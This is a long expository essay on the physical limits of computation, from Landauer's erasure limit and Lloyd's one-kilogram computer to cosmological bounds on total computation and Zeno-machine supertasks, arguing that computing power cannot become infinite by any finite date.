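Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The reason is that the microscopic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. Erasure turns both a 0 and a 1 into a 0, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules.

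Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but it doesn't limit how fast bits can be erased. At room temperature, one watt is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second, and two watts are enough for twice as many. Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy, but refrigeration cancels the saving. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. The minimum at that temperature is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would release about 70 joules into the room for each joule of heat it removed from the chip.

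A computer that erases bits must also get rid of the heat this produces. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) points out that heat leaves through the computer's surface, so the computing power of a large machine of this kind grows with its surface area rather than its volume. Beyond a certain size, only a shell near the surface could do useful work.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

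*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applies these limits to an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules. If all this energy drives logic gates, the speed limit 2E/πħ is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates slows each one by the same factor, so the limit on total speed is the same for parallel and serial machines.

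Lloyd estimated memory by calculating the entropy that a kilogram's worth of energy, E, would have if it filled the litre as radiation, rather than by using Bekenstein's formula. The radiation would have a temperature, T, of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. Its entropy would be 4E/3T, which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. This is far below Bekenstein's limit for the same litre, but close to the most that known kinds of particle could store there. Having 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold.

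A computer in this state would no longer contain ordinary matter. It would be about 40 times as hot as the centre of the Sun, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. He assumes that somebody could contain it and control every particle, and admits that this is unlikely. Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second, or roughly ten billion times while light crossed the machine. Only calculations that divide into a great many separate parts could make full use of it.

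Lloyd also describes a milder version made of solid matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and the ordinary electrical forces between particles did the switching, the computer could do about 10^40 operations a second without exploding.

He then considers the kilogram as a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. The speed limit would not change, because it depends only on energy. The memory would fall to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, and each bit would flip in about the time light takes to travel around the hole. Every bit could therefore influence every other within about one operation, which would suit calculations whose steps depend on one another.

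| One kilogram in the form of | Operations per second | Bits | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^15 |
| Radiation in a litre | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

Black holes lose energy as radiation, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd estimates that this black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. To read the answer, someone would have to decode it from the radiation.

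Black holes also limit the speed of a computer of fixed size, even if its energy can increase. Adding energy to a sphere of radius R eventually turns it into a black hole, and any further energy makes the hole larger than R. A sphere with a radius of one metre becomes a black hole at a mass of 6.7 × 10^26 kilograms, more than a hundred times the mass of the Earth. The same formula as before limits its speed to about 4 × 10^77 operations per second.

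### Computing without erasing

If every operation in the ultimate laptop erased a bit at room temperature, the laptop would give off about 4,000 times as much power as the Sun. But operations don't have to erase anything. A NOT gate erases nothing, because flipping its output recovers the input, whereas an AND gate does erase information, because it gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs and the output alone doesn't show which pair went in.

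In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps alone. It keeps a record of its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which clears the record without irreversibly erasing any data. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli discovered reversible computing independently. Toffoli's gate has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs, and combinations of these gates can compute anything that ordinary logic gates can.

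Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit in principle, but reversible circuits need extra steps and storage, and they have to run slowly to save energy. An ordinary chip changes voltages abruptly and loses the energy as heat, whereas an adiabatic chip changes them gradually and can recover most of it. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing these circuits, halving the speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation.

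A reversible gate can lose as little energy per operation as one likes if it runs slowly enough, but the loss reaches zero only when the gate stops. This reconciles two claims that seem to conflict. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) finds no fundamental lower bound on the energy that a reversible gate loses. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, showed in 2022 that a reversible computer must still give off some heat.

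If the loss per operation is proportional to speed, four times as many gates running at half speed give off the same total heat and do twice as many operations. Doubling the dimensions of a large computer gives it four times the surface for cooling and room for eight times as many gates. Its computing power then rises fourfold if its gates erase bits and about 5.7-fold if they are reversible. Reversible logic therefore raises the heat limit on a large computer's power, but that limit is still finite for any machine of finite size.

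Reversible chips are at an early stage. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. The best-known recent one is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that, according to the company, early tests of its components pointed to electricity savings of about 50%, though nobody had verified this independently. In August 2025 the chip used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had limited its first chip to simple logic, shift registers and adders, and that the second would aim for competitive performance. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's early chips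 as proofs of concept, not commercial products. A 30% saving is useful in a data centre, but it does not come close to testing Landauer's limit, because ordinary chips lose far more energy per operation than the limit requires.

Correcting errors takes energy even in a computer that uses reversible logic. The computer has to discard the information about what went wrong, and Landauer's limit applies to every bit of it. Lloyd assumed that the ultimate laptop would radiate these bits away from its surface, and found that it would overheat if it made more than about one error in every 10^10 operations. Even at that rate it would need about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, so he concluded that it would have to run below its maximum speed.

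### Jordan's objection

The speed theorem limits how often a system can reach a fully distinguishable state. Lloyd's figure also assumes that every operation leads to such a state. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that an operation need not do so.

Suppose a computer has to apply G gates in order, and a counter records how many it has applied. In an ordinary computer, the counter has a definite value at each moment, and every tick produces a distinguishable state. Jordan's counter is a quantum wave spread over about G values at once, and the gates take effect as the wave moves along the counter. The wave has to travel its own width before the computer's state is fully distinguishable from its earlier state, and by then it has passed G gates. The computer therefore goes through only about three distinguishable states, however large G is.

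Idle steps before and after the real gates ensure that the wave starts with none of the work done and ends with nearly all of it done. In Jordan's worked example, a measurement at the end gives the finished result at least 88% of the time. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the timings are linked so that the gates never get out of order.

In the basic version, a calculation with a thousand times as many gates runs at a thousandth of the speed, but with a millionth of the energy, so it performs a thousand times as many gates per second for each joule. Because this ratio grows without limit as G increases, energy alone cannot set a maximum computing speed.

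This does not show that a computer could become infinitely fast, because the ratio of speed to energy in Jordan's machine can grow without limit, but its speed does not increase. To make it faster at a fixed energy, its designers would have to strengthen the forces between its parts as G grows. Jordan leaves open whether speed could grow without limit if both the energy and these forces stayed below a fixed maximum. Nobody knows whether such a machine could tolerate noise and imperfect parts.

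Because of this objection, Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 is a limit for classical computers, and a quantum computer might exceed it. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) had already described the step from the theorem to a rate of computation as Lloyd's conjecture. Cottrell and Montero (2017), in *Complexity Is Simple!*, show that the conjecture holds for classical computers, in which each operation leads to a fully distinguishable state. Without that condition, they know of no useful bound based on energy.

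Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited speed, and he shows how two further assumptions would restore a limit. If signals travel no faster than v and a cubic metre holds at most ρ bits, neighbouring bits are about 1/ρ^(1/3) metres apart. A gate that acts on two of them then takes at least

t = 1/(vρ^(1/3))

The ultimate laptop holds 2.1 × 10^31 bits in a litre, so neighbouring bits are 3.6 × 10^-12 metres apart and light takes 1.2 × 10^-20 seconds to travel between them. If all the bits take part in gates at that pace, the laptop performs about 10^51 gates per second, close to Lloyd's figure. The two figures are close because, in hot radiation, the spacing between bits is close to the typical wavelength, and light crosses that distance in roughly the time a bit needs to flip.

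The result depends on the information density. Using Bekenstein's limit of 1.6 × 10^42 bits for the litre would raise the maximum to roughly 10^65 gates per second. Jordan is not sure the argument holds at the extreme densities that gravity allows, because distance may no longer have its usual meaning there. Despite his objection, there is still a finite bound for any known form of matter, but it depends on limits to information density and signal speed as well as energy.

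### Which limits depend on gravity

The speed theorem follows from the basic equations of quantum mechanics, so it can fail only if they do. Landauer's limit follows from standard assumptions about heat and the fact that microscopic physics never turns two different states into the same state. The speed-of-light limit rests on a postulate of relativity that has strong experimental support. Physicists do not yet have a theory of quantum gravity, which would combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, but none of these three limits requires one.

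Bekenstein's limit is harder to classify because his argument used black holes, yet the strength of gravity does not appear in the formula. In 2008 Horacio Casini proved a version of it within ordinary quantum field theory, using a definition of entropy that subtracts the entropy of empty space. But a limit on usable memory also has to exclude exotic possibilities, such as an unlimited number of particle types, which would let a computer store unlimited information in the choice of particle. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) rules this out using an unproven conjecture about quantum gravity.

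Black-hole computers depend even more on unfinished theory. Lloyd's version works only if information that falls into a black hole comes out again in the hole's radiation, and if somebody could prepare the hole so that its natural behaviour carried out the desired calculation. He leaves both questions to a future theory, which would also have to describe what happens at distances of around 10^-35 metres and times of around 10^-43 seconds, where physicists expect both quantum effects and gravity to matter.

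Gravity is negligible in the one-litre computer, whose radius is more than 10^25 times that of a black hole with the same mass. Its memory can be calculated from the known particles and ordinary thermodynamics, so the estimate of about 10^51 operations per second does not need a theory of quantum gravity. An unknown kind of matter that stored far more information in the same space could raise that estimate, and physicists currently have only conjectures about whether anything would then keep it finite.

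## Physical limits on all the computation within reach

A computer of finite size and energy, made from any known form of matter, has a finite maximum speed. Total computing power could still become infinite if the number of computers did, but that would require infinite matter and energy. The limit therefore depends on how much matter and energy a civilisation can reach, and how soon.

### Why every date has a ceiling

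The argument against a singularity has three premises:

- for a region of a given size and energy, there is a maximum number of operations per second;
- up to any given date, the energy in a finite region never exceeds some finite amount;
- a civilisation that starts in a finite region can reach only a finite region by any given date, because nothing travels faster than light.

Together they imply that the civilisation's computing power is finite at every date. This alone would not rule out a singularity, because the hyperbola 1/(T − t) is also finite at every date before T. But everything the civilisation reaches before T lies inside the region that light could reach by T. That region is finite, so computing power stays below a single maximum for the whole period before T. This is true for any T, so there is no date before which computing power passes every finite level.

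The argument also holds if the universe is infinite. Even if space contains infinitely many stars, only finitely many lie within a thousand light-years, and a civilisation that sets out today can't use any others in the next thousand years. If an infinite universe already contains infinitely many civilisations, their combined computing power may be infinite now. That would not be a singularity, because the total would not have risen from a finite level to an infinite one.

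The expansion of space can increase the distance to a remote galaxy faster than light travels, but Ord (2024) points out in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* that this doesn't let information travel faster than light.

### Cubic growth

Suppose a civilisation expands at the speed of light in every direction and gets the same computing power from each cubic light-year it fills. After t years it fills a sphere with a radius of t light-years, so its computing power grows as t³. According to Ord, new resources could support at most cubic growth in the long run, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth beyond the solar system as "slow and cubic".

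In the notation used earlier, cubic growth follows dA/dt = kA^(2/3). The exponent is below one, so growth is slower than exponential. The growth rate after t years is 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. An economy that needed 3% more matter every year would therefore outgrow its supply after a hundred years, even if its ships travelled at the speed of light.

Better technology could get more computing power from each cubic light-year, making growth faster than cubic while the improvements lasted, but the physical bounds on a single computer limit these improvements. *Computational capacity of the universe* (Lloyd, 2002) gives a deliberately high estimate of the world's computers at the time, which comes to about 10^23 operations per second. Suppose this figure doubled every 18 months while the civilisation expanded at the speed of light and turned all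 the matter it met into Lloyd's one-kilogram ultimate laptops. At the density of stars and gas near the Sun, roughly 6 × 10^27 kilograms per cubic light-year, continued doubling would require more than the physical maximum after about 320 years. If the computers were made of solid matter at 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, this would happen after about 260 years.

Gravity adds another limit. A ball of computers as dense as water would collapse into a black hole once its radius reached about 4 × 10^11 metres, which is less than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Light travels the length of that radius in 22 minutes. Cubic growth can therefore continue for long only if the computers are far apart.

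### How the premises could fail

The premise about maximum speed would be false if a machine of fixed size and energy could run arbitrarily fast. Jordan's objection showed that fixed energy alone does not rule this out, so the premise also relies on limits to signal speed and to how much information a given space can hold. Matter with no limit on its information density would undermine the premise.

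The premise about energy would fail in a universe that collapsed. As space contracts, the wavelength of any radiation in it shrinks and its energy rises. Lloyd calculated how this affects computation near the big bang, and noted that the same results apply in reverse to a final collapse, or big crunch. In a universe filled with radiation, the maximum number of operations per second is inversely proportional to the square root of the time left. The maximum is a million times greater a trillionth of a second before the end than one second before the end, and it goes to infinity at the end.

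Mathematically, this is a finite-time singularity in computing power. But the total computation is finite, because the remaining time shrinks faster than the speed rises, and the last second allows only 2N operations. For an infinite total, the energy would have to rise at least as fast as one over the time left. Tipler's proposal for infinite computation in a collapsing universe therefore needs a more powerful source of energy than this.

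Lloyd doubts that even the speed would become infinite, because quantum gravity probably sets a maximum energy density. It is also unclear how any computer could hold together in such conditions. But his calculation shows that the energy premise is a claim about the actual universe, which is expanding, and does not follow from the speed of light.

The premise about reach would be false if signals could travel faster than light, or if somebody could build shortcuts through space. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) mention wormholes and artificial "baby universes" as possible ways around their limits, but call them far more speculative than anything else they discuss. One wormhole would not be enough for a singularity, since it would lead to one more region that a civilisation could explore no faster than light. The builders would need infinitely many wormholes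 before a fixed date, or one that opened onto an infinite amount of usable matter.

### How much the universe could have computed so far

A limit on computing power at each date still allows infinite total computation over all time if computers can run forever. Whether they can depends on the supply of energy and the future of the universe.

Lloyd first worked out a total for the past. Light has had time to reach us from a region whose volume is roughly (ct)³, where t is the age of the universe. If the average density of matter is ρ, the region contains energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the maximum number of operations per second, and multiplying by t gives a total of

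ρc⁵t⁴/ħ

If the universe has a density of about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years, the limit is roughly 10^120 operations. Lloyd ignored factors of ten or so throughout.

He estimated the same region's memory by calculating the entropy it would have if all its matter became radiation, which gave about 10^90 bits. The figure could be as high as 10^120 bits if gravity can store information, but only a theory of quantum gravity could confirm that. He estimated that human-made computers had done at most about 2 × 10^31 operations in total and could hold about 10^21 bits.

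These are upper limits on what a computer made from all the matter in view could have done. Lloyd also suggests that the universe has actually performed about 10^120 operations, if every interaction between particles counts as one. He admits that this claim is more controversial, but the upper limits do not depend on it.

Lloyd's total number of operations grows as the square of the age of the universe, so the maximum computing speed of the observable universe has risen in proportion to time. The speed has grown more slowly than the cube of time because expansion thins matter out while more of it comes into view.

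### The event horizon

The expansion of the universe may eventually put most of it permanently out of reach. Observations in the late 1990s showed that the expansion is speeding up, and cosmologists use the name "dark energy" for whatever causes the acceleration. In the simplest model, dark energy is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes. Distances between galaxies would then eventually grow exponentially.

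Under such expansion there is an event horizon, a distance beyond which light that leaves a galaxy now will never reach us. Let a(t) be the factor by which space has stretched since today. In a short time dt, light crosses c dt/a of distance as measured today, so the total distance it can ever cross is

c ∫ dt/a(t), from now to the infinite future

An event horizon exists if this integral is finite, as *On horizons and the cosmic landscape* explains. If the universe expands exponentially at a rate H, a(t) is e^(Ht) and the horizon is at a distance of c/H. In a universe that contains only matter, a(t) grows as t^(2/3) and the integral is infinite, so an observer who waits long enough can see objects at any distance. *The expanding universe* (2017) gives this example.

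The integral has the same form as the blow-up integral, where a finite result meant that a quantity could pass every level in a finite time. In this case, a finite result means that light covers only a finite distance in an infinite time.

Krauss and Starkman put the horizon at about 18 billion light-years. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond it. We see light that left them long ago, but light leaving them today will never reach us.

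With constant dark energy, cubic growth cannot last. The civilisation's frontier keeps moving, but galaxies recede ahead of it, so the amount of matter it can ever reach is finite. Computing power then has a single ceiling for all time, as well as a ceiling for each date. Ord notes that if the part of the universe we can affect has only finitely many possible states, even linear growth could not go on forever.

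### Krauss and Starkman's limit

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman use the event horizon to derive a limit on total computation. They imagine a civilisation that sends out a shell of self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate immediately, and beam the energy home.

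Because the energy has to come back, machines that leave today can usefully travel only halfway to the horizon, as measured in today's distances. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, which loses seven eighths of its energy on average. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy in matter within the horizon, or

E = Ω_m c⁵/128GH

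where G is the strength of gravity and Ω_m is the share of the universe's energy that is in matter, about 0.3. This comes to about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, equal to the mass-energy of about 2 × 10^20 Suns. The calculation assumes that dark energy already dominates completely. Allowing for the matter in today's universe would roughly double the result.

The next step is to find the minimum energy per bit. An event horizon gives off a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, with a temperature of

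T = ħH/2πk

This temperature is about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin. It never falls further if H is constant, and cooling a computer below it takes energy. Krauss and Starkman assume that processing each bit takes Landauer's minimum energy, kT ln 2. Dividing the total energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the whole future.

They also considered computing where the matter is and sending only the answers home. This avoids the loss of energy on the way back, but each computer has to finish before it loses contact. They found that this method processes about a sixth as many bits, because a central computer has no such deadline.

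Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. They don't show the calculation, but 1.35 × 10^120 is about 399 doublings from one, and 399 doublings of 18 months take 599 years. Growth from the actual level of computing in 2002 would use up the total about 150 years sooner. Even that overestimates how long growth could last, because the energy would take billions of years to arrive. In the earlier example, the speed of light ended exponential growth after 320 years, even without dark energy. The 600-year figure is therefore a valid upper limit, but Moore's law would end before the event horizon became the constraint.

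### Finite energy without a horizon

In their earlier paper, Krauss and Starkman argued that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy, even in a universe without an event horizon. Matter thins out as space expands, and a collector's gravity can pull in matter only from a limited distance. In a flat universe made of matter alone, ever larger structures might keep forming, but the largest would collapse into black holes with their inhabitants inside.

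Their calculation for collecting radiation is especially relevant to singular growth. Suppose the collector is a black hole with energy E. The area over which it catches radiation is proportional to E², while the radiation around it thins out with time. Its energy grows as

dE/dt = γE² t^(−8/n)

where γ is a constant and n depends on what the universe mostly contains. For a universe of matter, n is 3. The E² alone would give hyperbolic growth and a singularity, but the factor t^(−8/n) falls so quickly that its total over all future time is finite. As in the earlier examples of growth that depends on the date, E reaches infinity only if it starts large enough. By their estimate, the black hole would need about ten thousand times the mass of the entire visible universe. Any smaller one collects a finite amount and then almost stops growing.

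### Dyson's proposal for endless thought

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) had already asked whether finite energy could be enough. He assumed a universe whose expansion was slowing down, as most cosmologists then did. He supposed that a living thing could be copied into a colder form that had the same experiences more slowly. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast but use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

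If the civilisation halves its temperature after each year of subjective experience, the next subjective year takes twice as long and costs half as much. The costs add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

so infinitely many subjective years use only twice the energy of the first. The durations double each time instead of halving as they do in Yudkowsky's schedule, so the process takes forever.

Waste heat complicates the plan, because the heat a creature produces falls as the square of its temperature, while the most it can radiate falls as the cube. Below a certain temperature, it would overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the creature thinks for a while, then sleeps while it continues to radiate. Suppose its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall as t^(−p). Its rate of thought then falls as t^(−2p) and its rate of energy use as t^(−3p). The total number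 of thoughts is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and the total energy is finite if p is above 1/3, so the creature can think infinitely many thoughts on finite energy if p is above 1/3 and at most 1/2.

For example, suppose p = 0.4 and the creature starts at t = 1, having one unit of thought and using one unit of energy per unit of time. It has had 45 units of thought by t = 100,000 and 495 by t = 10^10. Its total thought grows without limit, but its total energy use never exceeds 5 units.

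Even if Dyson's scheme works, it does not produce a singularity in finite time. The total amount of computation grows without limit, but only over infinite time, and the civilisation's computing power falls towards zero. In Lloyd's collapsing universe, computing power becomes infinite but the total amount of computation stays finite. Finding a way to compute forever would therefore not bring a singularity in computing power any closer.

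### The dispute over Dyson's proposal

Krauss and Starkman objected that the scheme cannot work in a universe with a cosmological constant. Radiation from the event horizon sets a minimum temperature, so each thought requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply of energy allows only finitely many thoughts.

They also argued that it fails in any other expanding universe. The sleepers need an alarm clock to wake them, and the clock uses energy. Even a clock that used almost none would eventually break, and nobody would be awake to repair it. Cooling also becomes a problem, because a creature can hardly radiate heat once the wavelength of the radiation is much longer than its body, unless it grows as space expands.

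Their most general objection comes from quantum mechanics. A finite system has discrete energy levels, including a lowest one. Each irreversible computation gives off heat and leaves the system at a lower level, so an infinite number of computations would need infinitely many levels to descend through. They argue that a finite system doesn't have that many, so it must eventually reach the lowest level and stop computing.

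Dyson (2001) replied in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, which defines life as a material system that acquires, stores, processes and uses information. Digital life would handle information in discrete units, as a computer does, and analog life would handle it in continuously varying quantities. Dyson came to think that Krauss and Starkman were right that digital life must end, but that analog life might survive forever. Computing power measured in operations on bits is digital, so his concession applies to it.

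In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney (2002) agreed that a cosmological constant would end all computation. But they argued that if dark energy slowly thins out, the event horizon grows and the temperature of its radiation falls in proportion to 1/t. This is faster than Dyson's civilisation needs to cool, so his scheme becomes possible again. They also argued that a growing horizon keeps making lower energy levels available, so the system never reaches a lowest level. They call this argument speculative. Krauss and Starkman's objection assumes a finite system, and Freese and Kinney aren't sure that a system with such levels still counts as finite.

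*Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* supports Krauss and Starkman's view. It suggests that a dying civilisation might instead leave messages for later ones to preserve some of its knowledge.

### Reversible computing and repetition

The 2004 limit assumes that processing each bit uses kT ln 2 of energy, but Landauer's minimum applies only to bits that the computer erases. A reversible computer could therefore, in principle, do more than 1.35 × 10^120 operations with the same energy if it ran slowly enough. In their earlier paper, Krauss and Starkman accept that, on favourable assumptions about heat, finite energy could support infinitely many reversible operations.

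But most of those operations would repeat earlier ones. A computer with three bits has eight possible states. If it runs reversibly and nothing disturbs it, it returns to its starting state within eight steps and then repeats the cycle. A computer with N bits has 2^N states, so one with 10^120 bits could take up to 2^(10^120) steps before repeating, which is far more than the 2004 limit but still finite.

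To do something new after that, the computer would need more memory or new information. With constant dark energy, it can collect only a finite amount of either. It could erase some of its memory to make room, but erasing takes at least Landauer's minimum energy per bit. Freese and Kinney think computation could go on forever in some accelerating universes, but they too accept that a civilisation there could hold only a finite number of memories.

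Thermal noise would probably stop a real machine much earlier. With constant dark energy, the temperature never falls to zero, so random disturbances continue at some average rate. Running more slowly reduces the heat from each operation but gives noise more time to disrupt the operation. Over an infinite time there would be infinitely many errors, and correcting them takes energy even with reversible logic, so the machine's energy supply would run out.

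### Whether dark energy stays constant

The limits on total computation depend heavily on dark energy, although the premises that rule out a singularity at any date don't involve it. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. As space expands, that density stays constant if w is exactly −1, falls if w is above −1, and rises if w is below −1.

| Dark energy in the far future | Event horizon | Temperature of the horizon's glow | Endless computation with finite energy |
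|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (w = −1) | Fixed size | Stays near 3 × 10^-30 K | Only by repeating itself, and only without noise |
| Thins out slowly (w fixed between −1 and −1/3) | Grows | Falls towards zero | Disputed |
| Disappears, leaving matter | None | No glow from an event horizon | Disputed |
| Gets denser (w below −1) | Shrinks | Rises | No |

For w below −1, Krauss and Starkman find much tighter limits than their main figure. The glow gets hotter over time in this case, so a civilisation should compute early. With w at −1.2, scattered computers would do up to 10^10 times as much computation as a central one.

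If w stayed below −1, the universe would grow to infinite size in a finite time, a singularity that cosmologists call the big rip. For w = −1.2, it would come roughly 55 billion years from now. Computing power would fall to zero as the big rip approached, because the event horizon would shrink to nothing and the parts of a machine could no longer exchange signals.

The team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from Arizona, reported in March 2025 that changing dark energy fitted the data better than a cosmological constant. When the team combined its data with observations of the big bang's afterglow and of exploding stars, the preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which set of exploding stars it used. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. Late in 2025, the Dark Energy Survey team recalibrated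 the set that had given 4.2, which lowered that figure to about 3.2. The evidence is good reason to doubt that w is exactly −1, but not enough to reject it.

These results are also hard to turn into a forecast. The DESI team's main analysis assumed that w changes linearly as space expands. In the fit that most strongly favors a changing w, its value is now about −0.75 and rising. If that trend continued, matter would outweigh dark energy again once distances had grown about fourfold, and there would be no event horizon. But the line was fitted only to past expansion, and formulas with quite different futures could fit the same data.

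Without an event horizon, a civilisation could reach an unlimited amount of matter over time. In a universe dominated by matter, the amount within reach would grow roughly in proportion to time. Krauss and Starkman would still object that the civilisation could bring home only a finite part of the energy. Even if it used the matter on site, its computing power would grow only linearly.

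## Proposals for infinitely many steps in a finite time

A supertask consists of infinitely many steps completed in a finite time. The philosopher James Thomson coined the word in 1954, in a paper arguing that supertasks are impossible. To carry one out, a computer would have to escape at least one of the physical limits described so far, and writers have proposed several ways to do this.

### Zeno machines

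One of Zeno's paradoxes concerns a runner who covers half of a track, then half of what remains, and so on, passing infinitely many halfway points before she finishes. The mathematician Hermann Weyl argued in 1927 that anyone who accepts this should also accept that a machine could complete infinitely many separate acts in a finite time. Philosophers call it a Zeno machine. Its first step takes half a second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so it completes them all in one second.

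A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed program and unlimited memory. Müller (2011) writes in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* that the philosopher Jack Copeland has repeatedly presented an accelerating Turing machine, which speeds up on Zeno's schedule, as a possible machine that could do more than any ordinary computer.

The machine's computing power would have a true singularity. With τ seconds left, it does between 1/τ and 2/τ steps per second, so its speed roughly follows a hyperbola. Its total number of steps grows much more slowly, by one each time the remaining time halves. It has done 10 steps with about a thousandth of a second left and 20 with about a millionth left.

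One weakness in Weyl's comparison is that the runner moves smoothly at a constant speed, and we divide her run into infinitely many parts only when we describe it. A machine has to change its state at every step, and each change has to be faster than the last.

### Whether the idea is coherent

Thomson imagined somebody switching a lamp on and off infinitely many times in two minutes, at ever shorter intervals. He argued that the lamp could be neither on nor off at the end, because every switch was followed by another that reversed it. In 1962 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied that Thomson had described the lamp's state only before the two minutes were up. That description does not determine its state at the end, so there is no contradiction.

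The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) illustrates this with an example from John Earman and John Norton. A metal ball bounces on a metal plate, and each bounce lasts half as long as the one before, so the ball comes to rest after infinitely many bounces. The lamp ends up on if contact with the plate completes its circuit, and off if contact breaks it. Both endings are consistent with Thomson's description.

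A computer also needs an output. Suppose a Zeno machine searches the digits of π for the sequence 777 and turns on a lamp if it finds one. If the lamp is still dark after the infinite search, there is no such sequence. Müller objects that we can read the lamp this way only if we assume it stays as the machine left it. Under the same assumption, he argues, a display that shows the latest digit of π should show the last digit after the search, but π has no last digit. He concludes that a Zeno machine either has no output or involves a contradiction.

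This argument doesn't seem to work against the lamp. The lamp changes at most once, so its state settles before the search ends and can persist, whereas the display never settles and has no final state to keep. We can therefore assume that an indicator keeps its state if it has stopped changing, which gives the lamp a definite result and implies nothing about the display. Müller rejects three other principles that might separate the two cases but doesn't consider this one. He also thinks there is little hope of proving such machines contradictory in every possible world.

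In *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, Ord and Kieu (2005) tested Zeno machines against the standard method for proving that a computer cannot do something, and found no logical inconsistency. Zeno machines therefore appear to be logically possible, but physics may not allow them.

### What a Zeno machine would need

Halving one second 144 times gives about 4.5 × 10^-44 seconds. This is less than the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, the scale at which physicists expect current theories to fail. The machine would reach this point on its 144th step. If it checked one digit of π per step, it would have checked only 144 digits by then, and 777 does not appear among them.

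The energy requirement also grows without limit, because under Margolus and Levitin's speed limit the minimum energy doubles with every step. It is about 2 × 10^-19 joules at step 50, 0.0002 joules at step 100 and 3.7 billion joules at step 144, nearly as much as a tonne of TNT releases. Step 337 alone would need more energy than Krauss and Starkman thought a civilisation could ever collect. Jordan's quantum counter avoids this energy limit, but it leaves the timing of each step very uncertain, and a Zeno machine has to finish every step on schedule.

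Gravity would stop the machine much sooner. Because of signal delay, no part can be wider than the distance light travels during one step. From about step 143, the energy needed inside such a small region would turn it into a black hole.

*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) argues that the parts of a Zeno machine would have to move faster than relativity allows, become smaller than quantum mechanics allows, or both. The idea of a Zeno machine implicitly relies on Newtonian physics, which sets no maximum speed or minimum size.

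Newton's physics does allow some supertasks. In 1996 the philosopher Jon Pérez Laraudogoitia imagined a row of identical particles with gaps of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on between them. A moving particle hits the first and stops, the first moves off and hits the second, and so on. If the moving particle's speed would take it across the whole row in one second, infinitely many collisions happen in that second, although nothing moves faster than the original particle. The collision rate goes to infinity only because the row contains infinitely many particles, and so infinite mass, in a finite length.

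A Zeno machine would also need unlimited memory to do more than an ordinary computer. With finite memory, it would eventually repeat itself, so an ordinary computer could find the same result in finitely many steps. *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?* (2009) notes that the memory could fit into a bounded space if its parts kept shrinking, but it would still need infinitely many parts. Bekenstein's limit rules this out for any finite region with finite energy.

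### A computer that runs forever outside a black hole

In relativity, the time that passes between two events depends on the path a traveller takes between them. This suggests a supertask in which the computer does not have to speed up. If the computer follows a path on which infinite time passes while an observer follows one on which finite time passes, the observer might receive the result of an endless calculation.

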